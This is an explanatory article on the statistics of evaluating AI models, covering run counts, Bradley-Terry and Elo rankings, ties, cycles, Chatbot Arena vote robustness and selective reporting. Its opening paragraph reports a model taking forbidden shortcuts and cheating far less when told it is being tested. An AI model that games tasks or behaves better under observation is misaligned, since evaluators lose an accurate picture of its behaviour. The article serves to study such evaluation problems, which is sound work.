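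The same researcher found that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. In one environment designed to elicit cheating, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognise a test without being told, its cheating rate in tests may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

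### A success in every completed run

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This proves that the attack is possible under the test's conditions. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

How well a result measures reliability depends on the number of runs. For an unbroken series of successes, the rule of three works in reverse and gives a lower bound on the success probability. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are consistent with a probability as low as 37%, ten in ten with 74%, and 100 in 100 with 97%. The institute's earlier tests used ten attempts per model, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

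Far fewer runs can show that one model is better than another. UK AISI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. If each model had four runs, four successes against none would have a p-value of 0.03. With ten runs each, ten successes against none would have a p-value of about 0.00001.

Most results are less one-sided. In the tests that Yellow describes, one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. Those successes prove that the attack is possible, but a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about once in 35 series.

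The same model can succeed in some runs and fail in others even when nothing else changes. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times with the same instructions against the same deliberately vulnerable computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a smaller Qwen model in 25. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in its 100 runs.

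Earlier studies typically reported between one and ten runs per model. A model with a 56% chance of success will succeed three to eight times in about 95% of ten-run series. About a quarter of its three-run series will be all successes or all failures, giving a false impression of consistency.

Erdem's results also show why it matters which runs are counted. Overloaded Anthropic servers cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and the other 61 all succeeded, so its success rate was 61% of all runs or 100% of completed ones. The second figure is the better guide to the model's ability if the interruptions were unrelated to how an attack was going, although longer runs have more chances to be interrupted. An earlier draft of the study counted the interruptions as refusals, which would have made a server fault look like evidence of safety.

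## How does the Bradley-Terry model rank competitors whose performances overlap?

The weaker of two competitors sometimes does better in a single contest. In Erdem's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's attack succeeded in 85 runs out of 100 and GPT-4o-mini's in 56. In about 8% of random pairings of one run from each, GPT-4o-mini would succeed and Gemini would fail. Ranking models allow for such upsets. They give each competitor a single number, its strength, and use the difference between two strengths to calculate how often each side should win.

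### From overlap to a win probability

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the basic idea in 1927. A competitor's performance in a contest is its strength plus a random error, and the better performance wins. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, each competitor's performances form a bell curve centred on its strength. The closer two centres are, the more the curves overlap and the more often the weaker side wins.

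Suppose the curves each have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 0.36 apart. If the two errors are independent, the difference between performances has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The stronger side wins whenever this difference is above zero, which happens 60% of the time. The overlap, or the area under both curves, is 86%.

| Win probability of the stronger side | Elo gap | Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Overlap |
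|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 0.18 | 93% |
| 60% | 70 | 0.36 | 86% |
| 75% | 191 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 90% | 382 | 1.81 | 36% |
| 99% | 798 | 3.29 | 10% |

A ranking can be certain even when performances overlap a lot. If one debater has a 60% chance of winning each contest, the other has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being level or ahead after 1,000 independent contests. An observer would then know which debater is stronger, but would still expect the weaker one to win 40% of future contests. More contests can always make the ranking more certain, but the overlap limits how well anyone can predict the next result.

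### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different formula. If the strengths of A and B are *s*₁ and *s*₂, A wins with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( −( *s*₁ − *s*₂ ) ) ).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Converting each competitor's strength score *s* to *π* = exp(*s*) often makes the model easier to work with, because A's odds of beating B are then the ratio of their *π* values. If A has a *π* of 3 and B has a *π* of 1, A wins 75% of the time.

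Thurstone's picture leads to this formula if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). A normal distribution arises when a performance is the average of many random influences, and a Gumbel distribution typically arises when it is the best of many random attempts.

Suppose debater A writes three drafts and submits the best, while debater B writes only one, and all four drafts come from the same source. Each draft is equally likely to be the best of the four, so A has a three in four chance of winning. The debaters' *π* values are 3 and 1, the numbers of drafts they wrote.

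By this reasoning, a debater that picks perfectly from 16 drafts should beat a copy with one draft 94% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its one-draft copy 77% of the time, the rate expected from picking perfectly among about 3.3 drafts. Some shortfall is unsurprising because the model choosing the drafts could not know exactly what the judge would prefer, and the assigned answers also affected the verdicts.

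The model can also compare competitors that never meet, such as two attackers with the same target. Suppose an attacker's odds of success are its *π* divided by the target's difficulty. Among pairs of attempts in which only one attacker succeeds, the difficulty cancels out, and the odds that it was the first attacker rather than the second depend only on their *π* values. Gemini's odds of success were 5.67 to 1 and GPT-4o-mini's were 1.27 to 1. The ratio is 4.45, so Gemini should be the one that succeeds in 82% of these pairs, which is a gap of 259 Elo points.

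The choice between normal and Gumbel errors rarely matters. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. The models differ more when competitors are very unequal. When both of those win rates are 90%, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A 1.2% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 0.5%. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the fitted models are usually very similar.

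### Elo ratings

The Elo scale is the Bradley-Terry scale in different units, with one unit of *s* equal to 173.7 Elo points. The system that Arpad Elo designed for chess also has its own way of estimating strength. After each game, a player's rating changes by

*K* × ( result − expected result ),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With *K* = 20, a player who beats an equal opponent gains 10 points, and one who beats an opponent rated 382 points higher gains 18.

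This suits people whose strength changes over time, because recent games count most, but it suits a fixed AI model less well. With *K* = 20, the rating of a player whose strength never changes keeps fluctuating around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 42 points, even after thousands of games. The rating also depends on the order of the games. For this reason, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, chose to compare language models with a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the results at once.

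### Strength is relative to the noise

The model measures a strength gap in units of the random variation, so noisier verdicts shrink the gap. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, a gap of 382 points. If the judge then decides half of the contests by coin toss, A's win probability falls to 70% and the gap to 147 points, even though neither debater has changed.

Something similar may explain why, in Khan and colleagues' tournament, the Elo gap between the same two debaters was 263, 191 or 147 points, depending on which of the three judges decided the debates. The judges may differ in how reliably they notice the better argument, or in what they consider better. Either way, Elo gaps measured with different judges are not directly comparable.

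The link between overlap and win probability also assumes that the two performances vary independently. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) extends Thurstone's model to allow correlated performances, which can occur, for example, when a hard question makes both sides do worse. If the curves overlap by 86% and the performances have a correlation of 0.5, the stronger side wins 64% of contests instead of 60%. The extension also allows some competitors' performances to vary more than others'. But win counts alone do not determine all these quantities, because different combinations of them can produce the same win probabilities.

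### Fitting three debaters

Suppose A, B and C hold ten debates per pair. A beats B 6–4, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 6–4. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the strengths that make these results most probable. There is no simple formula for the answer, but Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a quick procedure that updates one competitor at a time:

new *π* = ( sum over wins of *π*ₒ / (*π* + *π*ₒ) ) / ( sum over losses of 1 / (*π* + *π*ₒ) ),

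where *π*ₒ belongs to the opponent in that contest. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than one over a weak opponent.

1. Every debater starts with a *π* of 1.
2. A has 12 wins and 8 losses, and each counts ½. A's new value is 6 / 4 = 1.5.
3. B's four wins over A now count 0.6 each and its seven over C count 0.5, for a total of 5.9. Its six losses to A count 0.4 each and its three to C count 0.5, for a total of 3.9. B's new value is 5.9 / 3.9, or 1.51.
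4. The same calculation gives C 0.81.
5. The updates repeat until the values stop changing.

B is slightly ahead of A after one round, but A overtakes it in the next. The values settle in the ratio 1.99 to 1.73 to 1. In Newman's tests with 1,000 players, this procedure took about 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's original procedure.

| Pair | Observed win rate of the first | Fitted win probability | Elo gap |
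|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% | 24 |
| B against C | 70% | 63% | 96 |
| A against C | 60% | 67% | 120 |

The fitted probabilities differ from the observed rates for each pair, but they reproduce each debater's total wins. A's expected wins are 5.3 against B and 6.7 against C, which add up to the 12 it won. A maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model always reproduces these totals.

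The fitted model gives A only a 53% chance of beating B because it also uses their results against C. A has odds of 1.5 against C, and C has odds of 3/7 against B, so A's indirect odds against B are the product, 0.64, or a 39% chance. The fitted 53% lies between this and the direct 60%, with the direct contests counting about twice as much.

### What happens to an unbeaten competitor

If a competitor has won every contest, maximum likelihood gives it infinite strength. Suppose D beats an average opponent five times out of five. The probability of that result is 25% if D is 200 Elo points stronger, 62% at 400 points and 95% at 800. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Newman's formula divides by zero in this case because D has no losses.

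Likewise, a ranking of attackers and the systems they attack would assign infinite strength to any system that had resisted every attempt, even if it had faced only a few.

A *prior*, an assumption about the strengths made before seeing the results, solves this. Newman's prior is equivalent to giving every competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. D's record becomes 6–1, which puts it 311 points above average. After 20 straight wins, D would be 529 points above average. The prior hardly matters for a competitor with many wins and many losses. For a record of 60–40, it changes the estimate from 70 points to 69.

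*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes another version in which the strengths follow a normal distribution whose spread the model also estimates. Any of these priors gives a finite estimate, but for an unbeaten competitor that estimate depends heavily on the prior. Without a prior, the exact 95% interval for D's lead after five wins runs from −15 Elo points to infinity.

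Estimates can also be infinite when every competitor has lost at least once. Suppose two debaters from one laboratory always beat two from another, but within each laboratory, each debater has sometimes beaten the other. The estimated gap between the laboratories is then infinite. If debaters from the two laboratories never meet, the results contain no information about the gap.

The mathematician Lester Ford gave the general condition in 1957. However the competitors are divided into two groups, at least one member of each group must have beaten a member of the other. Some researchers meet the condition by leaving out competitors, as with the three excluded from Newman's data on dominance among 66 vervet monkeys. With a prior, no one has to be left out, but where no results link two groups, the estimated gap between them comes from the prior alone.

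### How uncertain is a strength?

For two competitors who meet directly in *n* contests, the uncertainty follows from the standard error of the win rate, √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ), where *p* is A's win probability. A small change in the win rate changes the estimated strength difference by 1 / ( *p*(1 − *p*) ) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the strength difference:

1 / √( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ).

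For evenly matched sides, *p* is ½ and this becomes 2 / √*n*. In Elo points, the 95% interval is then the estimate plus or minus 681 / √*n*.

| Margin of error, in Elo points | Contests if evenly matched | Contests if one side wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±100 | 47 | 129 |
| ±50 | 186 | 515 |
| ±25 | 742 | 2,061 |
| ±10 | 4,637 | 12,881 |

Lopsided pairs need more contests because the stronger competitor usually wins, so each result gives less information about the gap in strength. It therefore makes sense to match competitors of similar strength, as Swiss-style tournaments do.

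Detecting a gap of 50 points with 80% power takes about 380 contests, roughly twice the 186 that give a margin of ±50.

### What indirect comparisons add

Contests against shared opponents also provide information, but less than direct ones. If A, B and C are about equally strong, and A and B have each faced C *n* times, those 2*n* contests give as much information about the gap between A and B as *n*/2 direct contests would.

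The gain grows with the number of shared opponents. If *m* similar competitors all meet each other *n* times, the results measure every gap as precisely as *n* × *m* / 2 direct contests would. With ten competitors, 37 contests per pair therefore give margins of about ±50 points. That takes 1,665 contests in total, whereas measuring each of the 45 pairs separately would take 8,370.

The model needs fewer contests because it describes all the pairs with very few numbers. In the tournament of Khan and colleagues, 19 differences in strength were enough to calculate a win probability for every pair of debaters, including the many pairs that never met. To do this, the model has to assume that odds multiply along a chain of opponents, which is false if the competitors form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

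When two competitors have each played *N* contests against a large common field, the margin of error for the gap between their ratings is about 681 × √( 2 / *N* ). The ranking of language models in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) provides a rough check on this rule. Its 167 players played 87,958 matches, an average of 1,053 each, and every player had at least 400. The rule gives ±30 points for 1,053 matches, and the paper reports intervals of about ±30 to 39. We would expect somewhat wider intervals than the rule gives because some matches were uneven and the number of matches varied between players.

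The researchers calculated the paper's intervals by *bootstrap*. They repeatedly drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the model each time. They drew prompts instead of single matches to account for the links between matches on the same prompt.

A ranking can also look precise when it has little data behind it. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics using 13,952 comparisons. Each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, and the rule gives a margin of around ±205 Elo points for that many. Such data can show broad differences in quality, but not which of two similar arguments is better.

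### Intervals for ranks

Readers usually want to know a competitor's rank, which is also uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) shows that the error of each estimated strength is approximately normal even when most pairs never meet, and uses this to construct intervals for ranks. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to ten ways of detecting wrong answers from language models.

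A competitor's best possible rank is one more than the number of competitors whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of competitors minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own.

| Debater | Elo rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1120 | 1080 to 1160 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1070 | 1030 to 1110 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1060 | 1020 to 1100 | 1 to 3 |
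| D | 960 | 920 to 1000 | 4 |

Only D's rank is settled. The intervals for the ratings would have to be somewhat wider for all four ranges to hold at once with 95% confidence.

The recipe is cautious, because two competitors can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. If each rating has a margin of 40 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has a margin of 40 × √2, or about 57 points. A is 60 points ahead of C, so A is probably stronger, although their intervals share 20 points. Calculating an interval for the difference directly is a more accurate way to decide whether one competitor is better than another.

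McCabe and colleagues simulated 100 contests between each pair of methods for every combination of language model and dataset. One method's rank interval contained only sixth place. Results like this need careful interpretation because simulating more contests can narrow the intervals without adding new data.

If the interval for the difference in strength between two competitors includes zero, a ranking should give them a shared position or show the range of possible ranks. An interval that includes zero does not show that they are equally strong. To show that they are practically equal, an experimenter has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter. If that limit is 50 Elo points and the two really are equal, it takes about 414 direct contests to have an 80% chance that the 90% interval lies entirely between -50 and +50 points.

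### Contests that end in a tie

The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so the simplest solution is to count each tie as half a win for each side. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* instead enters each tie as two results, a win for each side, which gives ties twice the weight of other contests. If A wins six contests, B wins two and four are tied, counting ties as half-wins gives a score of 8–4, a gap of 120 Elo points, while entering each tie twice gives 10–6, a gap of 89.

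Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a contest is a tie if the difference between the performances is too small for the judge to notice. A's chance of winning is

*π*₁ / ( *π*₁ + *ν* × *π*₂ ),

where *ν* is at least 1 and grows with the smallest difference the judge can notice. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the chance of a tie proportional to √( *π*₁ × *π*₂ ), so that A wins with probability

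*π*₁ / ( *π*₁ + *π*₂ + *ν* × √( *π*₁ × *π*₂ ) ).

The next table shows what both models predict if equal competitors tie 30% of the time.

| Ratio of the *π* values | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 to 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 9 to 1 | 11% | 20% |

In Davidson's model, the odds in contests that have a winner are still the ratio of the *π* values, so an Elo gap keeps its usual meaning for those contests. Counting ties as half-wins changes that meaning. When the *π* values have a ratio of 3 to 1, Davidson's model gives a gap of 191 points, while half-wins would give 133. Point gaps therefore can't be compared directly between rankings that treat ties differently.

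Both extensions use a single number to describe how common ties are. Ameli and colleagues found that this led to errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Letting the tendency to tie vary between competitors reduced the errors by a factor of about a hundred.

Some researchers declare a tie when two scores are close. Grishina and colleagues ranked 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets, treating each dataset as a contest. They ran every algorithm with ten random seeds and called a contest a tie if the two algorithms' scores, plus or minus one standard deviation, overlapped. This stops tiny differences from counting as full wins, but it discards information, because a small lead that appears on most datasets is evidence of a real difference.

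### Adding terms for side, order and judge

A competitor that gets the easier side more often can look stronger than it is. Suppose two debaters, A and B, are equally strong, having the correct answer is worth 200 Elo points, and A has the correct answer in 70% of their debates. A will win about 60% of them, and the basic model will rate A 73 points above B.

Swapping answers removes this bias, but the basic model still underestimates real differences. With the same 200-point advantage, it will report a true gap of 35 points as only 26. The remedy is to include the advantage in the calculation:

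log odds that A wins = *s*₁ − *s*₂ + side + order.

The side term is positive when A has the correct answer and negative when B does. The order term works the same way for speaking second or appearing first on the page. The model estimates both advantages together with the strengths. Statisticians use the same method for home advantage in sport, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The separate ratings that Khan and colleagues used for correct and incorrect answers also let the advantage of having the correct answer differ between debaters.

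The model can estimate these terms only if the circumstances vary. If A speaks second in every debate, the model can't separate the benefit of speaking second from A's strength.

Differences between judges are harder to include. One judge may favour the first answer on the page, which an order term for that judge can capture. Judges may also disagree about which debater is better, and combining their verdicts can then produce an unexpected ranking. Suppose we measure the strength of each judge's preference in log odds, and 70% of judges prefer A by 1 while the other 30% prefer B by 3. A wins 52.6% of contests, so the basic model ranks A first, even though the average log odds favour B by 0.2.

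Both rankings are valid: the first shows who wins more often before a randomly chosen judge, and the second shows whom the judges prefer when the strength of each preference counts. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies the second kind. Finding that ranking requires the same judge to compare the same two competitors on the same task several times. One verdict per judge isn't enough, however many judges there are, because an overall win rate of 52.6% fits many different mixtures of opinion.

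The number of repeats needed provably depends on the method. The most obvious method estimates each judge's preference within fixed limits and averages the estimates. It needs at least about four times as many repeats to detect a gap half as large. Better methods need only a fixed number of additional repeats each time the gap halves. But few datasets contain repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

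### How many comparisons make a ranking stable?

Levtsov and Ustalov tested this with nine programs that detect toxic comments. They ranked the programs using between 10 and 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons per pair, repeated the ranking 100 times at each sample size, and counted how often the order differed from a ranking based on 100,000 comparisons per pair. They settled on 12 × *m* × log(*m*) comparisons per pair for *m* competitors. With natural logarithms, nine programs need about 237 comparisons per pair, or about 8,500 in total.

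If the programs were evenly matched and the comparisons independent, 237 comparisons per pair would give margins of about ±21 Elo points. The formula should therefore work when neighbours in the ranking are more than about 21 points apart, and may fail when they are closer. Levtsov and Ustalov chose the factor of 12 by trial and error, and their three datasets each compare six to nine systems. An experimenter who knows what size of gap matters can instead calculate the required number of comparisons directly.

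Frequent ties increase the number of comparisons needed. When the toxicity programs could only answer yes or no, 88% of comparisons were ties, so only about 28 of the 237 per pair had a winner. In a simulation with five text-generating models, the correlation with a reference ranking was still 0.8 when half of the comparisons were ties. Two separate swaps between neighbours would produce a rank correlation of 0.8 among five competitors, so the broad order was preserved but individual positions were less reliable.

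In another test, three models answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, and the fitted ranking consistently favoured one of them. Any ranking by estimated strength puts some competitor first, so readers need the uncertainty intervals to judge whether the order reflects a real difference in strength.

A stable ranking can also measure the wrong thing. In the main toxicity data, a program won a comparison if its stated probability was closer to the correct label. XGBoost only gave probabilities of 0 or 1, so it beat more cautious programs whenever it was right. It had the highest Bradley-Terry strength of the nine programs but the lowest accuracy, 75.4%, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed its lead.

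## When does a ranking built from wins mislead?

A precise ranking can still be wrong about who would win a particular contest, or about what the wins show. This can happen when competitors beat each other in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a few votes decide first place, developers publish only their best entries, or judges reward something other than quality.

### Rock, paper, scissors

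Suppose debater A beats B in 70% of their debates, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If each pair holds ten debates and the results match these rates, every debater has ten wins and ten losses. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three the same strength and predicts an even contest for every pair, although each pair has a clear favourite. More debates would make the ratings more precise but would not correct these predictions.

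The ranking also depends on how often each pair meets. If A and B meet 100 times while the other pairs still meet ten times each, the model puts A 62 Elo points above C, although C wins 70% of the debates between them. If B and C meet 100 times instead, B ranks first.

Many automatic evaluations use an AI judge to compare every system with one fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in such judges' preferences, which make the ranking sensitive to the choice of baseline. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C comes first when A is the baseline, A comes first when B is, and B comes first when C is. The paper recommends a round-robin tournament, in which all pairs meet, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit, and found that this agreed better with human rankings. This method removes the dependence on a baseline, but the fitted strengths still can't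 describe a real cycle.

Fang and colleagues describe a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*, which the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model both require. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. The Bradley-Terry model also requires A's odds of beating C to equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C.

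| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | What the results fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | The Bradley-Terry model |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | Strong stochastic transitivity, but not Bradley-Terry |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Neither, though the order A, B, C is still correct |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | No order at all |

A cycle in the observed results may be luck. If three equally strong debaters hold an odd number of debates per pair, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. A simple test of the Bradley-Terry model is to add up the log odds around the circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model makes each one a difference between two strengths, so the three should cancel to zero. In a cycle of 70% win rates, they add up to 3 × 0.85, or 2.54. The standard error for *n* contests per pair is

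√( 3 / ( *n* × 0.7 × 0.3 ) ),

which is 1.2 for ten contests, so the sum is just over two standard errors from zero. A cycle of 60% win rates takes about 66 contests per pair to detect with 80% power.

Violations of strong stochastic transitivity without a cycle are harder to find. In the third row of the table, the tester must show that 60% is really lower than 70%, which takes about 350 contests per pair. Testing many competitors also produces false alarms. Twenty debaters form 1,140 groups of three, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 57 false alarms even if the model were exactly right.

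Cycles can come from the judge as well as the competitors. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o as the judge than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But when judges compared two answers directly, reasoning step by step increased both their accuracy and the rate of cycles, so fewer cycles don't always mean a better judge. If the judge scores each answer separately and the ranking uses the average scores, cycles can't occur, because numbers always have an order.

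When a cycle is real, the table of win rates for each pair is the most informative result. Someone who needs a single order can rank competitors by their average win rate against all the others, but that order doesn't predict individual matchups.

### First place by two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing as few as two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview.

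Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find promising ones:

1. They fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and start with the two closest competitors on either side of the position in question.
2. For each vote, they estimate how much removing it would change the gap between those two.
3. They remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit.
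4. They refit the model exactly and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, they try the next pair.

The refit confirms every reported reversal, but the search can miss others. The search takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on a model's estimated strength. Removing a loss raises that strength by roughly *p*, the model's predicted chance of winning the contest, divided by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all its contests. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.2, and it had a 95% chance of winning a contest it lost. Removing that loss adds 0.95 / 1,000 to its strength, or about 0.16 Elo points, and removing two such losses adds about a third of a point.

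The leader was therefore probably ahead by only a fraction of a point. When two models have 5,000 votes each, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 14 points, so an interval for the difference would already have shown that first place was undecided.

Checking how few contests must be removed to reverse a ranking is more informative when the lead is statistically significant. Suppose A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 contests. The 95% interval for A's win probability just excludes 50%, yet removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the data, puts B ahead. With a million contests, a lead of 501,000 to 499,000 is equally significant, but removing only 0.2% of the data reverses it.

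Ordinary intervals don't reveal this because they measure how much the result would vary if the contests were redrawn at random. Removing a random 2% of contests takes away A's wins and losses in almost equal numbers. Huang and colleagues found that removing a random 1% of votes left the same model in first place in 77 of 100 trials on the Chatbot Arena data and in every trial on the other datasets.

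Their check is useful because votes are not really random draws. Some people vote many times, and others vote carelessly or dishonestly. If 201 suspicious votes could have produced a lead, a reader has reason to ask where those votes came from, even if the lead is statistically significant.

The table shows how many votes they had to remove. The last column applies to rankings that let models share first place when their intervals overlap.

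| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change first place | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

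Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also has far fewer votes and only six models. When a lead barely reaches statistical significance, reversing it takes a larger share of the votes in a small dataset than in a large one. A tennis ranking based on 278 matches, with no expert judges, was almost as robust as MT-bench.

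They recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing questions that separate the models better, and checking the quality of votes. Since September 2025, the site (now called Arena) has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Removing votes just because the result was surprising would be a mistake, since real upsets are part of the evidence and a ranking without them would exaggerate the gaps between models.

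### The best of 27 entries

A developer can also get a higher rating by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions were identical, their scores would differ by luck, and the highest would probably be above the true score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score among ten identical entries is on average 1.5 standard errors above the true score, and the highest among 27 is 2.0 above. The next table converts these gaps into Elo points, assuming evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings.

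| Identical versions tested | Expected inflation with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and that 38-point gap is more likely to partly reflect a real difference between the versions.

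*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate much larger gains from private testing. It gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. Its own simulation of identical models found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

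The company's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives two reasons why one version scores highest. It may have been lucky, a bias that shrinks as votes accumulate, or voters may really prefer it, in which case the test has helped the developer choose a better model.

The distinction is sound, and it makes the 100-point figure a poor estimate of how much luck inflates scores. But the complaint still partly stands, because a developer who tests 27 versions can choose the one that best suits this site's voters, an advantage over a rival who tests only one. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. LMArena replies that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

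Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena has not adopted either. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private versions and sends the results only to the developer. Since September 2025, though, it has marked the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. A score based only on fresh votes has no selection bias, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, adding an equal number of fresh ones only halves the bias.

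The same selection could make a safety test misleading. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model with 100 independent attacks each, and each attack has a 3% chance of success. Any one version has only a 5% chance of resisting every attack, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 27 will. A reader who sees only that version's result would wrongly treat it as good evidence that the attack success rate is below 3%. The developer should report how many versions it tested and retest the one it chose.

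### Votes for bold type and long answers

A ranking may partly measure preferences that have little to do with the quality people want to know about. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied such preferences on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They reconstructed the answers as the voter saw them for 137,293 votes with a clear winner. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure, much as one adds a term for speaking order.

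An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 18 Elo points. The increase in odds was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These estimates account for which model wrote each answer and for the other measured features.

Small advantages like these can change a ranking a lot when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

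The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from tests that don't use such votes. Among the 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from the formatting adjustment could easily be due to chance.

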